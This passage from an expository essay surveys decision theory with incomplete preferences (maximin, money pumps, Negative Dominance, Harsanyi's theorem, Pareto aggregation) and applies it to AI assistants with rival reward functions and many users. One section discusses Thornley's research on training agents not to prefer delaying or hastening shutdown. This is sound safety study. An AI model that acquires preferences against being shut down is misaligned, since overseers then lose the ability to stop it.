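To see why, suppose the clerk thinks the product is between 60% and 80% likely to be defective. An immediate refund is worth between 2 and 4, and asking for the product back is worth between 2.8 and 3.4. The refund is at least as good as a sure 2 under every belief in the range, so by Consistency the second ranking puts it at least as high as a sure 2. At 60% the refund is worth only 2, so it is not at least as good as a sure 2.1 under every belief. By Caution, the second ranking therefore puts a sure 2.1 at least as high as the refund. The same goes for any amount above 2, so the refund must rank level with a sure 2, its lowest value. By the same reasoning,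 asking for the product back ranks level with a sure 2.8, so the clerk should ask for it back.

The result depends mostly on Caution, which is open to dispute. Under Caution, the lack of a conclusive case for a gamble is a reason to avoid it, however good the gamble would be under most of the beliefs. A less cautious decision-maker could accept Consistency and complete the ranking with the Hurwicz criterion instead.

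Applying the theorem to rival reward functions also requires a common scale. A sure 2 is worth the same to the clerk under every belief, but an assistant with three reward functions needs outcomes that have the same value under all three. Danan's version for societies also needs a common scale, because it replaces sure outcomes with outcomes that give everybody equal utility. The theorem therefore supports maximin over beliefs more directly than maximin over rewards.

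Maximin also violates full independence. Suppose one option is worth (2, 0) under two functions and another is worth (0.5, 0.5). Maximin prefers the second, whose lowest value is 0.5. Mixing each half and half with a third option worth (0, 2) gives (1, 1) and (0.25, 1.25), and maximin then prefers the first mixture. The preference reverses because the third option offsets the first option's low value under the second function, and maximin favors this kind of hedging.

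### Money pumps

An agent that follows maximality may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off according to every function in its set. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) examines whether the possibility of such exploitation can show that rational preferences must obey expected utility theory. A money-pump argument is meant to show that an otherwise rational agent who violates a given requirement of rationality would sometimes pay for something it could have had for free, even though it foresaw the whole series of choices.

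The argument for completeness needs an option slightly better than A. Suppose A+ is worth 0.5 more than A under every function, so its values are 4.5, 2.5 and 1.5. A+ dominates A, but B is still incomparable with both. The assistant starts with A+.

1. Somebody offers B in exchange for A+. Neither dominates the other, so maximality permits the trade.
2. The same person then offers A in exchange for B. Again neither dominates, and maximality permits this trade too.

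The assistant ends up with A and has lost 0.5 under every function. E-admissibility also permits both trades. Neither rule requires them, so the assistant might keep A+, but only by luck. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, note that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best money pumps against cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers x to y, y to z and z to x.

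The default-keeping rule avoids this loss if the default is whatever the assistant currently has. The assistant then refuses B in the first step. It accepts only trades to options that dominate what it has, so no series of trades can leave it with something worse than it started with. Maximin also rules out B, because it ranks A+ above A and A above B.

Minimax regret is easier to exploit because its choices between pairs of options can form a cycle. Suppose that x is worth (1, 1, −2), y is worth (−1, 2, −1) and z is worth (0, 0, 0). Between x and y, the largest regrets are 1 for x and 2 for y, so the rule picks x. It also picks y over z and z over x, again with largest regrets of 1 and 2. An agent that applies the rule to one trade at a time will pay a small fee to exchange y for x, another to exchange x for z, and a third to get y back.

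Defenders of incomplete preferences usually reply that an agent can consider options it has already passed up. After trading A+ for B, the assistant can refuse A and anything else that A+ dominates. This is a form of resolute choice, which means making a plan and keeping to it. Sami Petersen defends incomplete preferences against money pumps in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An important idea in the paper is which prospects an agent may choose *ex ante*, before it acts. From the start, the assistant can see that the trades lead to A+, B or A. Only A+ and B are undominated, so it may plan for either but not for A.

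The reply makes the assistant's choices depend on its history. Two assistants with the same reward functions, each holding B, may respond differently to an offer of A because one of them used to have A+. Gustafsson and some other philosophers consider this irrational because they hold that a preference between two options should not depend on the past. The reply also requires the assistant to remember which options it has turned down. After many trades that list may grow long, and the assistant may behave more and more as if it had a complete ranking.

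Thornley answers that designers of an artificial agent mainly need to know whether they can build one that makes a plan and keeps to it, and they plainly can. Whether resolute choice is irrational in this sense matters little to the design.

The question matters to Thornley because of a proposal for AI systems that do not resist shutdown. Developers would train an agent to have preferences between courses of action that end in shutdown after the same number of steps, but none between courses of different lengths. The agent would then have no reason to give anything up to delay or hasten its shutdown. If money pumps gave it a reason to complete its preferences, it might acquire a preference about when to shut down, and the proposal would fail.

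Thornley's agents choose between unranked options at random, which none of the rules above does. Thornley defines a lack of preference as this behaviour. Thornley and coauthors trained simple reinforcement learning agents to behave this way by giving them less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of the same length. An assistant that treated A and B like this would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. It would still need resolute choice to avoid giving up A+ and later accepting A.

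### Taking the sugar

A different objection comes from gambles whose outcomes the agent cannot rank. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers people in the same position as the diner choosing between pie and sorbet. Francis and Gustafsson give the example of somebody who cannot rank a career as a lawyer, which pays better, against a career as a poet, which is more fulfilling. An extra dollar of salary on either side does not settle the matter. A fair coin toss then decides the career, and the person can choose between these gambles:

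| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Lawyer | Poet |
| Sweetened | Poet + $1 | Lawyer + $1 |

A simple argument favors the sweetened gamble. Swapping its two outcomes gives a gamble that pays a lawyer's career plus a dollar on heads and a poet's career plus a dollar on tails. That gamble is better than the plain one however the coin lands. Swapping the outcomes of a fair coin toss should make no difference, so the sweetened gamble is better than the plain one too. It also dominates the plain gamble under the unanimity ordering, because it has a higher expected value under any utility function that values the extra dollar in both careers.

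The opposing argument compares the gambles one state at a time. If the coin lands heads, the person does not prefer being a poet with an extra dollar to being a lawyer. If it lands tails, the person does not prefer being a lawyer with an extra dollar to being a poet. Somebody who chooses the plain gamble can therefore be sure they won't regret it once the coin has landed. The argument relies on the principle that an agent may choose an option if there is no state in which the agent would prefer what the alternative gives. Hare calls this principle Recognition.

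In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader argues for the sweetened gamble by appealing to stochastic dominance. This rule ranks one gamble above another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a higher chance of reaching some, regardless of which state produces which outcome. Francis and Gustafsson agree and criticise the main reasons for comparing gambles state by state.

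One of those reasons is that people should defer to what they would think if they knew how the coin had landed. But knowing that they would have some attitude if they were better informed is not always enough reason to adopt it now. Suppose one gamble adds a dollar on heads and another adds the same amount on tails. A person should be indifferent between the gambles before the toss, even though they know they will not be indifferent between the results once the coin has landed.

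Another reason is that only final outcomes matter. If that meant ignoring every state in which the person has no preference, it would lead to a cycle. Take three equally likely states and three gambles:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | Lawyer + $1 | Poet | Lawyer |
| G₂ | Lawyer | Lawyer + $1 | Poet |
| G₃ | Poet | Lawyer | Lawyer + $1 |

G₁ is better than G₂ in the first state, and the person cannot rank them in the other two, so G₁ ranks above G₂. In the same way, G₂ ranks above G₃, and G₃ above G₁.

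Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly that swapping the two outcomes of a fair coin toss makes no difference, even when the person cannot rank those outcomes. Suppose the person cannot rank an apple against an orange but considers poison worse than both in every respect. Anyone willing to reason about probabilities at all should not mind which side of a fair coin gives the apple and which gives the poison, and likewise for the orange and the poison. Now take a gamble that gives an apple, an orange or poison in three equally likely states. Three swaps, each involving the poison, can exchange the apple and the orange and return the poison to its original state. If none of these swaps matters, exchanging the apple and the orange does not matter either. The argument relies on transitivity and on the sure-thing principle, under which people comparing two gambles can ignore any state where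 both give the same result.

Not everybody accepts these assumptions. In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Ryan Doody builds on Hare's puzzle to show that several plausible constraints on a decision theory for such people cannot all hold.

### Negative dominance

In the sugar case, at least one possible outcome of the sweetened gamble is better than a possible outcome of the plain one. Lederman found a case where even this is not true. Mira likes marbles and matchsticks but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. The pair (3, −1) stands for a trade in which she gains three matchsticks and loses one marble. (Lederman's own trades are slightly larger.) Mira does not prefer (3, −1) or (−1, 3) to keeping what she has, (0, 0), and she does not prefer (0, 0) to either trade.

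A fair coin toss between the two trades gives her one extra matchstick and one extra marble on average. If a set of utility functions, each linear in matchsticks and marbles, represents her preferences, the toss is exactly as good as a sure (1, 1) and dominates (0, 0). Yet whichever trade she gets, she won't prefer the result to what she already had. The assistant's toss between A and B also dominates N, but this is less puzzling because A alone dominates N.

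Lederman calls the principle that Mira violates Negative Dominance: if somebody prefers one gamble to another, they must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. It clashes with two other principles. One is independence. The other, Unidimensional Expectations, covers only gambles in which a single good varies. It requires somebody like Mira, who values each good linearly and is neutral about risk, to treat such a gamble as worth its average. The clash follows in five steps:

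1. By Unidimensional Expectations, an even chance of gaining or losing three matchsticks is as good as (0, 0). So is an even chance of gaining or losing three marbles.
2. By independence, a roll of a four-sided die that gives (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) or (0, −3) is also as good as (0, 0).
3. Replacing (−3, 0) with (−2, 3) and (0, −3) with (3, −2) improves two of the four outcomes in both goods. The new die roll is therefore better than (0, 0).
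4. The new die roll is an even mixture of two coin tosses. One is between (3, 0) and (3, −2), where only the marbles vary, and is worth (3, −1). The other is between (0, 3) and (−2, 3), where only the matchsticks vary, and is worth (−1, 3).
5. By independence, the new die roll is as good as a coin toss between (3, −1) and (−1, 3). That toss is therefore better than (0, 0), although neither of its outcomes is.

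A companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023), proves that the clash holds under much weaker assumptions, including some that allow for risk aversion and for each extra marble being worth less than the last. The clash does depend on the pattern of incomparable outcomes. Here, (3, −1) and (−1, 3) are each incomparable with (0, 0), but their midpoint, (1, 1), is better than (0, 0). This pattern is hard to avoid when the incomparability comes from trade-offs between two goods, since a person who is unsure about giving up marbles for matchsticks will usually be unsure about the reverse.

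Recognition would let Mira refuse the toss, but it conflicts with Unidimensional Expectations in other cases. Suppose she can choose between a gamble in which she loses three matchsticks on heads and gains three on tails, and one in which she loses one marble on heads and gains three on tails. The marble gamble is worth one marble on average and the matchstick gamble is worth nothing, so Unidimensional Expectations ranks the marble gamble higher. But Mira doesn't prefer the marble gamble's outcome in either state, so Recognition lets her take the matchstick gamble. Negative Dominance is weaker and does not have this consequence. It is also compatible with stochastic dominance, so somebody can consistently take the sugar and turn down Mira's toss.

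Anyone who represents preferences with a utility set has to give up Negative Dominance, because the unanimity ordering always satisfies independence. Francis and Gustafsson think that giving it up is right. They compare a job that pays 160,000 dollars with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with an even chance of either 100,000 dollars and 55 days or 200,000 dollars and 5 days. The gamble averages 150,000 dollars and 30 days, so the job is better on average in both respects. It seems reasonable to prefer the job to the gamble, even for somebody who cannot rank the job against either of the gamble's outcomes. In their view, Negative Dominance puts too much weight on whether one outcome is better overall and too little on the pay and holidays that make it better.

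Lederman is less satisfied with this answer. If Mira does not care about coin tosses for their own sake, it is strange that she must prefer a toss between two trades when she may decline each of them. Lederman suggests that this would be easier to accept if one of the trades were better for her but it was unsettled which. The suggestion fits rival reward functions well. If exactly one of two functions describes what Alice wants, then under either function the toss is an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1, and one of the outcomes is better than doing nothing. The objection is stronger when both functions count at once, as they do for Mira.

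The alternative is to keep Negative Dominance and give up independence, which Lederman shows is possible without giving up stochastic dominance. In the resulting theory, a gamble is worth its average if the person can rank all its outcomes against each other. An even chance of (3, 3) or (−1, −1) is therefore worth (1, 1), and Mira should take it, but she need not take the toss between (3, −1) and (−1, 3). However, Lederman sees no explanation for why independence should fail for someone neutral about risk. A third response is to treat the clash as evidence that rational preferences must be complete. Lederman considers that evidence weak, because the ranking of outcomes might be incomplete even if this makes the ranking of gambles untidy. He does not settle on any of the three.

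The choice rules differ over Mira's case too. If she can choose between (3, −1), (−1, 3) and (0, 0), Levi's rule excludes (0, 0), because one of the trades is always worth at least 1 on average whatever the weights. Maximality permits (0, 0) unless she can also choose a coin toss between the trades, which is better than (0, 0). An agent with its own coin can always make the toss available, so under maximality it should never choose (0, 0) when it has both trades to choose from. The agent also has to keep to the result, because once the coin has landed it has a trade that it cannot rank against (0, 0), and maximality permits it to reverse the trade if it still can.

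## Unanimity among people and the Pareto principle

When each utility function belongs to a different person, the unanimity ordering is the Pareto principle, which economists use to judge whether one option is better for a group than another. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) distinguishes two versions. Under the weak version, society should prefer x to y if everybody does. Under the strong version, society should also be indifferent if everybody is, and should prefer x if at least one person does and nobody prefers y. "Society" here means whoever ranks options on the group's behalf, such as a government or an AI system with many users.

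Suppose Alice and Bob share an assistant. One option is worth 6 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and another is worth 3 to Alice and 4 to Bob. The Pareto principle does not rank these options, because Alice prefers the first and Bob prefers the second. The principle has much stronger consequences if society's ranking must also obey expected utility theory.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out these consequences. His theorem has three conditions: each person's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory, society's ranking does too, and society respects the strong Pareto principle. Society must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities. For two people,

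W(x) = w_A · u_A(x) + w_B · u_B(x), with both weights positive.

To see why, let (4, 3) stand for an option worth 4 to Alice and 3 to Bob. Suppose the default is worth (0, 0) and two other outcomes are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). We set the default's social value to 0 and call the social values of the other two 10w_A and 10w_B.

1. Take any option worth (4, 3). A lottery with a 40% chance of (10, 0), a 30% chance of (0, 10) and a 30% chance of the default is also worth (4, 3).
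2. Alice is indifferent between the option and the lottery, and so is Bob. By the Pareto principle, society is indifferent too.
3. Society's ranking obeys expected utility theory, so the lottery has a social value of 0.4 × 10w_A + 0.3 × 10w_B = 4w_A + 3w_B. The option must have the same value.
4. No such lottery is worth (8, 6), but a coin toss between an option worth (8, 6) and the default is worth (4, 3). The option's social value is therefore twice that of the toss, or 8w_A + 6w_B. Similar mixtures cover all other pairs of values.
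5. Alice prefers (10, 0) to the default and Bob is indifferent, so society must prefer it and w_A must be positive. The same goes for w_B.

According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, but several later authors supplied other proofs. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) extends the result to rankings that are incomplete or discontinuous. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a society that violates the Pareto principle only slightly still ranks options by something close to a weighted sum.

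People who care about equality often reject the conclusion. Suppose the assistant can toss a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) or choose a sure (4, 4). Alice and Bob both prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 5. An observer who cares most about whoever ends up worst off would overrule their unanimous preference and choose (4, 4), because the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Applying maximin to expected utilities instead would favour the toss, but it would also rank the toss above both possible results, which violates expected utility theory. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) describe this as a choice between paternalism and irrationality.

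Some critics accept the supposed irrationality and question whether a social ranking should obey expected utility theory at all. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, cites the economist Peter Diamond as one of them. Tossing a coin for a prize gives both Alice and Bob a chance, and it is reasonable to think this is fairer than handing the prize to one of them.

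### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. With equal weights, an option worth 6 to Alice and 2 to Bob scores 8, and an option worth 3 to Alice and 4 to Bob scores 7. If Bob's weight is more than 1.5 times Alice's, the second option scores higher. Doubling all of Bob's utilities has the same effect as doubling his weight, even though his preferences stay the same. Greaves therefore accepts that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Counting everybody equally requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's, and their separate rankings do not provide one.

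Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that Harsanyi's sum of utilities may not be a sum of well-being. Suppose Alice is indifferent between one week of holiday and a coin toss between none and three weeks. Her utility for one week is then exactly halfway between her utilities for none and three. This may reflect how much she would enjoy each holiday, or only her dislike of risk. If it reflects only her dislike of risk, the utilities being summed do not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no settled quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to give it one.

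*A fungibility theorem*, an online essay, also arrives at a weighted sum, but starts from policies. It shows that if policies can be mixed at random, every policy that cannot be improved for one person without a loss to another maximises some weighted sum. Readers objected that the weights can depend on which options are available. For example, the Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Suppose Alice and Bob would otherwise get nothing and can choose any mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10). The Nash solution is then a fair coin toss between the two, worth (5, 5), which corresponds to equal weights. If (0, 20) also becomes available, the solution changes to a fair toss between (10, 0) and (0, 20), worth (5, 10), which maximises a weighted sum only if Alice has twice Bob's weight.

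Harsanyi's conditions do not allow such changes. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, a 2023 paper on AI agents that serve several people, stresses that the same weights apply in every state and to every policy. An assistant that bargained again for its users before each decision would not meet this requirement.

### People with more than one utility function

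Alice may be undecided herself, or the assistant may not know which of several functions describes her. Danan therefore gives each person a utility set and looks for a rule that turns any collection of these sets into a social ranking. Five conditions seem reasonable:

- Pareto indifference: if every function of every person gives x and y the same value, society judges them equally good.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on the values people's functions give to those two options.
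- Completeness: society ranks every pair of options or judges them equally good.
- Independence: mixing x and y with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change how society ranks them.
- Non-triviality: the rule does not judge all options equally good in every case.

Danan proves that no rule can meet all five. An example with only one person shows why. Suppose Alice has three utility functions:

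| Option | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 | −1 |

X₁ is better than N by 1 under two of Alice's three functions and worse by 1 under the third. When only X₁ and N are compared, the two favourable functions are identical, so they count once in her set. Swapping X₁ and N would therefore leave the comparison unchanged, so a complete ranking must rank them equally. The same is true of X₂ and X₃. By independence, a lottery with an equal chance of X₁, X₂ and X₃ is also as good as N. But this lottery is worth ⅓ under all three functions, so society is indifferent where Alice has a clear preference. Danan's proof extends the argument to every pair of options and any number of people, which leaves only the trivial rule.

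Averaging Alice's three functions would avoid the problem, since X₁ would then be worth ⅓ and rank above N. But the average counts a₂ and a₃ separately only because they differ on X₂ and X₃, so averaging violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Danan shows that any rule that picks one function from each person's set and takes a weighted sum also violates this condition. If each person has only one function, a weighted sum meets all five conditions.

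**Giving up completeness** leads back to unanimity. Danan also assumes continuity and the full Pareto principle, under which society ranks x at least as high as y if every function of every person does. The rule must then have a set Θ of weightings, and

x ≽ y exactly when Σ θᵢuᵢ(x) ≥ Σ θᵢuᵢ(y)

for every weighting θ in Θ and every choice of one function uᵢ from each person's set. If Θ contains all possible weightings, this is the Pareto ordering. A smaller Θ ranks more pairs.

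For example, suppose Alice has two functions and Bob has one, and Alice's weight may be anything from 40% to 60%. It is enough to check the two ends of the range:

| Option | Alice, a₁ | Alice, a₂ | Bob | 40%, a₁ | 40%, a₂ | 60%, a₁ | 60%, a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 15 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 8 | 13 | 7 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| R | −5 | −5 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

P has a higher weighted sum than R in all four right-hand columns, so society prefers P even though Bob prefers R. The Pareto principle alone cannot rank P and R. P and Q remain unranked, because Q has the higher sum when Alice's weight is 40% and a₂ is her function.

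**Giving up independence** leads to a form of maximin if two other conditions replace it. The first keeps independence for mixtures with an option that gives everybody the same utility under every function. The second, inequality aversion, requires that if society judges two options equally good, a half-and-half mixture of them is at least as good. The resulting rule scores each option by its lowest weighted sum, which is 7 for P, 6 for Q and 3 for R, so society chooses P. If all weightings are allowed, the rule depends only on the lowest utility that anybody could have, which is 5 for P and 0 for Q.

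Danan also combines the two rules. Society first uses unanimity over the weighted sums, which rules out R. When unanimity does not decide between two options, society compares their least favourable sums, which selects P over Q. Danan's conditions resemble Consistency and Caution, which Gilboa and coauthors used for a single decision-maker, but options that give everybody equal utility replace sure outcomes. A weaker version of these conditions allows a fixed compromise between the least and most favourable sums.

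None of these theorems determines how wide the range of weights should be. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that any method of getting a complete ranking from incomplete preferences involves a normative choice. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, see advantages in leaving a social ranking incomplete. They give the example of a pandemic, in which people who disagree about how much inequality matters may still agree on some policies.

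The Pareto principle also allows society to rank two options when everyone is undecided between them. Suppose Alice and Bob both take r₁ and r₃ from the earlier example seriously, so neither of them can rank action B against doing nothing. In the framework of Danan and colleagues, a social ranking can respect the Pareto principle and still drop r₃, after which B looks clearly better. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, rule this out by adding the principle that if nobody considers x at least as good as y, society should not either. They prove that society must then keep some weighted sum for every combination of people's functions. An assistant that followed this principle could not rank two actions if none of its users could rank them.

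### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everybody assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes. Without that assumption, people can agree on an action because they disagree about the facts. Suppose two duellists each value winning at 10, losing at −20 and walking away at 0, and each thinks he has an 80% chance of winning. Each expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 from the duel, so both want to fight. But one will win and the other will lose, so their combined value will be −10.

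Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that society should give it no weight. In his main example, an international organisation offers to build a bridge between a poor, traditional country and its fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want its old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to preserve that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without threatening it. Everybody wants the bridge, but Mongin holds that the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

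Mongin shows that in the standard model of choice under uncertainty, two people who have different beliefs and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will agree, for opposite reasons, on how to rank infinitely many pairs of actions.

A society with a single set of beliefs cannot respect all these agreements without favouring somebody. In the duel, no estimate of the odds makes fighting worthwhile overall unless one duellist has more than twice the weight of the other. Mongin reports a general theorem that if people's beliefs and values differ enough and society obeys the same axioms as they do, the weak Pareto principle forces society to adopt one person's beliefs or one person's utility function. Under the same conditions, no social ranking satisfies the strong principle. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, finds a similar impossibility for many other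 models of choice, except when everybody maximises expected utility with the same beliefs. Giving each person a set of beliefs helps only if the sets overlap. Otherwise, according to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), society has to leave somebody out.

One remedy is to apply the Pareto principle only where people agree on both the relevant probabilities and utilities. Mongin shows that this restriction avoids the impossibility theorem, but he does not consider it sufficient, because people can agree on a probability and all be wrong. Suppose an urn contains 99 black balls and one white ball. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who drew the white ball will answer "odd", since the other person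 probably drew a black one. If both answer "odd", the observer can infer that both drew the white ball and should reject their unanimous answer, since the total is two.

### Policies that settle bets

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell consider people with different beliefs who design an AI agent together. They call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for everybody, when each person judges policies by their own beliefs before the agent starts to act.

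In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20 and none is worth 0. Alice thinks the robot's camera is 90% likely to show the cake with a red tint and 10% likely to show it with a green one. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy, but a robot that maximised the equally weighted sum of their utilities would always split the cake, for a total of 40 instead of 30.

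Desai and colleagues prove that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when, for some starting weights, it always chooses the action that maximises

w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[U₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[U₂]

Here P₁ is the probability that the first person gave to what the agent has seen so far, and E₁[U₁] is that person's expected utility under their own beliefs. The agent therefore shifts weight towards whoever predicted its observations better. If the robot starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice has nine times Bob's weight. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20 for splitting it. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, the weights would never change and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

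Desai and colleagues tested an agent of this kind on a small grid. The first person wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails 20% of the time. When moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. The second person had given those eight successes a probability of only 0.8⁸, or about 17%. When moves could fail, the first move failed, which reduced the first person's weight to zero.

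The researchers also estimated what the losing person would expect from the agent at each point. In the first case, the second person's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. Someone in that position may want to abandon the agreement, so a policy that everyone accepts at the start may not keep everyone's support.

The cake policy is also a case of spurious unanimity. Alice and Bob both like it only because they disagree about the camera. If they agreed about the odds, they could not both expect more than 20. Whether an AI should follow such a policy depends on how people came to be subject to it. Two companies negotiating over a shared system may knowingly make such a bet, and each can be held to it. Members of the public who use an assistant have made no such bet, and it is hard to see why Bob should get less cake for being wrong about a camera.

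### An AI with many users

Developers who fit one reward model to comparisons from many people are aggregating preferences, even if they haven't chosen a rule for it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted model ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. It satisfies unanimity, because an answer that everybody prefers to another always gets the higher score.

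Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers x, y, z, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them y, z, x. Answer x wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Answer y wins 40% of its comparisons with x and all of its comparisons with z, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores y highest. If the developers had left z out of the data, the model would have scored x higher than y. Borda count also does not measure how much each user gains or loses, which was the problem with the college-admissions chatbot, so it cannot replace Harsanyi's weighted sum.

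Comparison data can contain spurious unanimity too. Suppose two annotators both prefer an answer that recommends building a road past their town. One wants more visitors and thinks the road will bring them, while the other wants fewer and thinks the road will divert them. The data record only that both picked the same answer. Mongin argues that a defensible version of the Pareto principle must take people's reasons into account, but a reward model trained only on picks is trained without those reasons. A developer could instead ask annotators which outcomes they want and use the best available evidence to predict the road's effects. Greaves notes a similar view in earlier work by Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that people are sovereign over their tastes but that their factual beliefs do not deserve the same deference.

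Even genuine preferences may be a poor guide to what benefits people. Mongin gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although stopping would be better for him overall. A society that respects unanimous preferences therefore does not necessarily make everybody better off.

### Do hypotheses have claims?

The mathematics is the same whether the functions belong to different people or are rival hypotheses about one person, and philosophers have applied a parallel of Harsanyi's theorem to moral theories. But only people have a claim to be served. If an assistant learns that r₃ does not describe Alice, it should drop r₃, and doing so wrongs nobody. Bob, however, still has a claim on the assistant even if Alice's preferences turn out to be easier to predict.

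Desai and colleagues note that the agent in the cake example behaves exactly like one that is unsure which of its two owners' utility functions is correct and updates its credences by Bayes' rule. An agent that reasoned this way about the duel would suppose either that the first duellist will probably win and only he matters, or that the second will probably win and only he matters. Fighting is better on both suppositions. If exactly one of them were true, their agreement would be a good reason to fight. But both duellists matter at once, so the agreement gives no reason to fight.

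The same difference applies to the clerk's two managers, who both favoured an immediate refund. If exactly one manager's view is entirely right, the clerk should give the refund. If both managers' values count, the clerk should settle the facts first. One manager thinks the product is 80% likely to be defective and the other thinks 60%, and their values favour the same action at 80% but different actions at 60%.

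The objection from fairness also applies only to people. A coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives Alice and Bob an equal chance. If the two numbers are values under rival hypotheses about Alice, the toss is worth 5 to her whichever hypothesis is true, and there is no second person to treat fairly. The case for a weighted sum is therefore stronger for hypotheses than for people. Credences in the hypotheses can also supply the weights, although the functions still need a common scale. Among people, choosing the weights is a moral and political decision that data about their preferences cannot settle.

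Unanimity and maximin also ignore duplicates, which suits an ensemble of similar reward models, but people with the same preferences should each count. If 999 users gain from an action and one loses slightly, the Pareto principle leaves the action unranked, just as it would if one gained and 999 lost. The one user may be entitled to a veto if the action would violate their rights, but not every small loss justifies one. When r₃ blocks an action that r₁ and r₂ favour, the assistant is only being cautious on Alice's behalf, not respecting a person's veto, and she may prefer it to take the risk.

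## Unanimity among moral theories

People can also be unsure which moral theory is right, or which account of what makes a life go well. The theories are rival hypotheses, like the assistant's reward functions, but watching Alice's choices will not show which is true. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, gives the example of Raphael, who has one pill. He can relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much worse pain of a donkey, Baldwin, and he is unsure whether animal suffering matters. The table adds invented numbers and the option of splitting the pill.

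| Option | Human-only theory (60%) | Inclusive theory (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Treat Martha | 10 | 4 |
| Treat Baldwin | 0 | 30 |
| Split the pill | 7 | 18 |

### The dominance principle

The dominance principle for moral theories is that a person should choose x over y if every theory in which they have positive credence ranks x at least as high as y, and at least one ranks x higher. Raphael should therefore use the pill, because all three ways of using it dominate doing nothing, though none of the three dominates another.

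The principle's main appeal is that it does not require comparing value between theories. Raphael does not have to know whether 10 units under the human-only theory are worth more or less than 30 under the inclusive one. Many philosophers doubt that this question has an answer. Riedener cites Edward Gracely, who calls such comparisons "essentially meaningless", and James Hudson, who sees no common measure between different theories.

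Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, examines a version by William MacAskill that is worded in terms of reasons. Under this version, people should choose x over y if some of their theories give them reason to do so and none gives them reason to choose y over x. A theory that cannot compare two options therefore doesn't block a choice between them, which can produce a cycle. Suppose one theory ranks x above y, another ranks y above z and a third ranks z above x, and each can compare only that pair. MacAskill's version then favours x over y, y over z and z over x. Requiring every theory to rank x at least as high as y prevents the cycle, but a theory that cannot compare the two then blocks the ranking.

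Dominance may not settle a choice even when the moral risk is all on one side. Tarsney's examples of such choices are abortion and eating meat. It is fairly clear that nobody is morally required to eat meat, and there is a substantial chance that eating it is wrong, so abstaining looks like the dominant choice. But people may have non-moral reasons to eat meat, such as taste or cost. If somebody gives any credence to a theory on which eating meat is harmless and those reasons count, eating meat ranks higher on that theory, and dominance no longer applies. Restricting the principle to moral reasons would make abstaining dominant again, but only for people who think that moral reasons always override other reasons.

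Accounts of welfare lead to the same difficulty. If welfare consists only of pleasure, a pleasant life in a simulation may be better than an ordinary one. If it also requires real achievements or relationships, the ordinary life may be better. Both accounts favour curing a headache when this makes nothing else worse, but few decisions involve no trade-offs.

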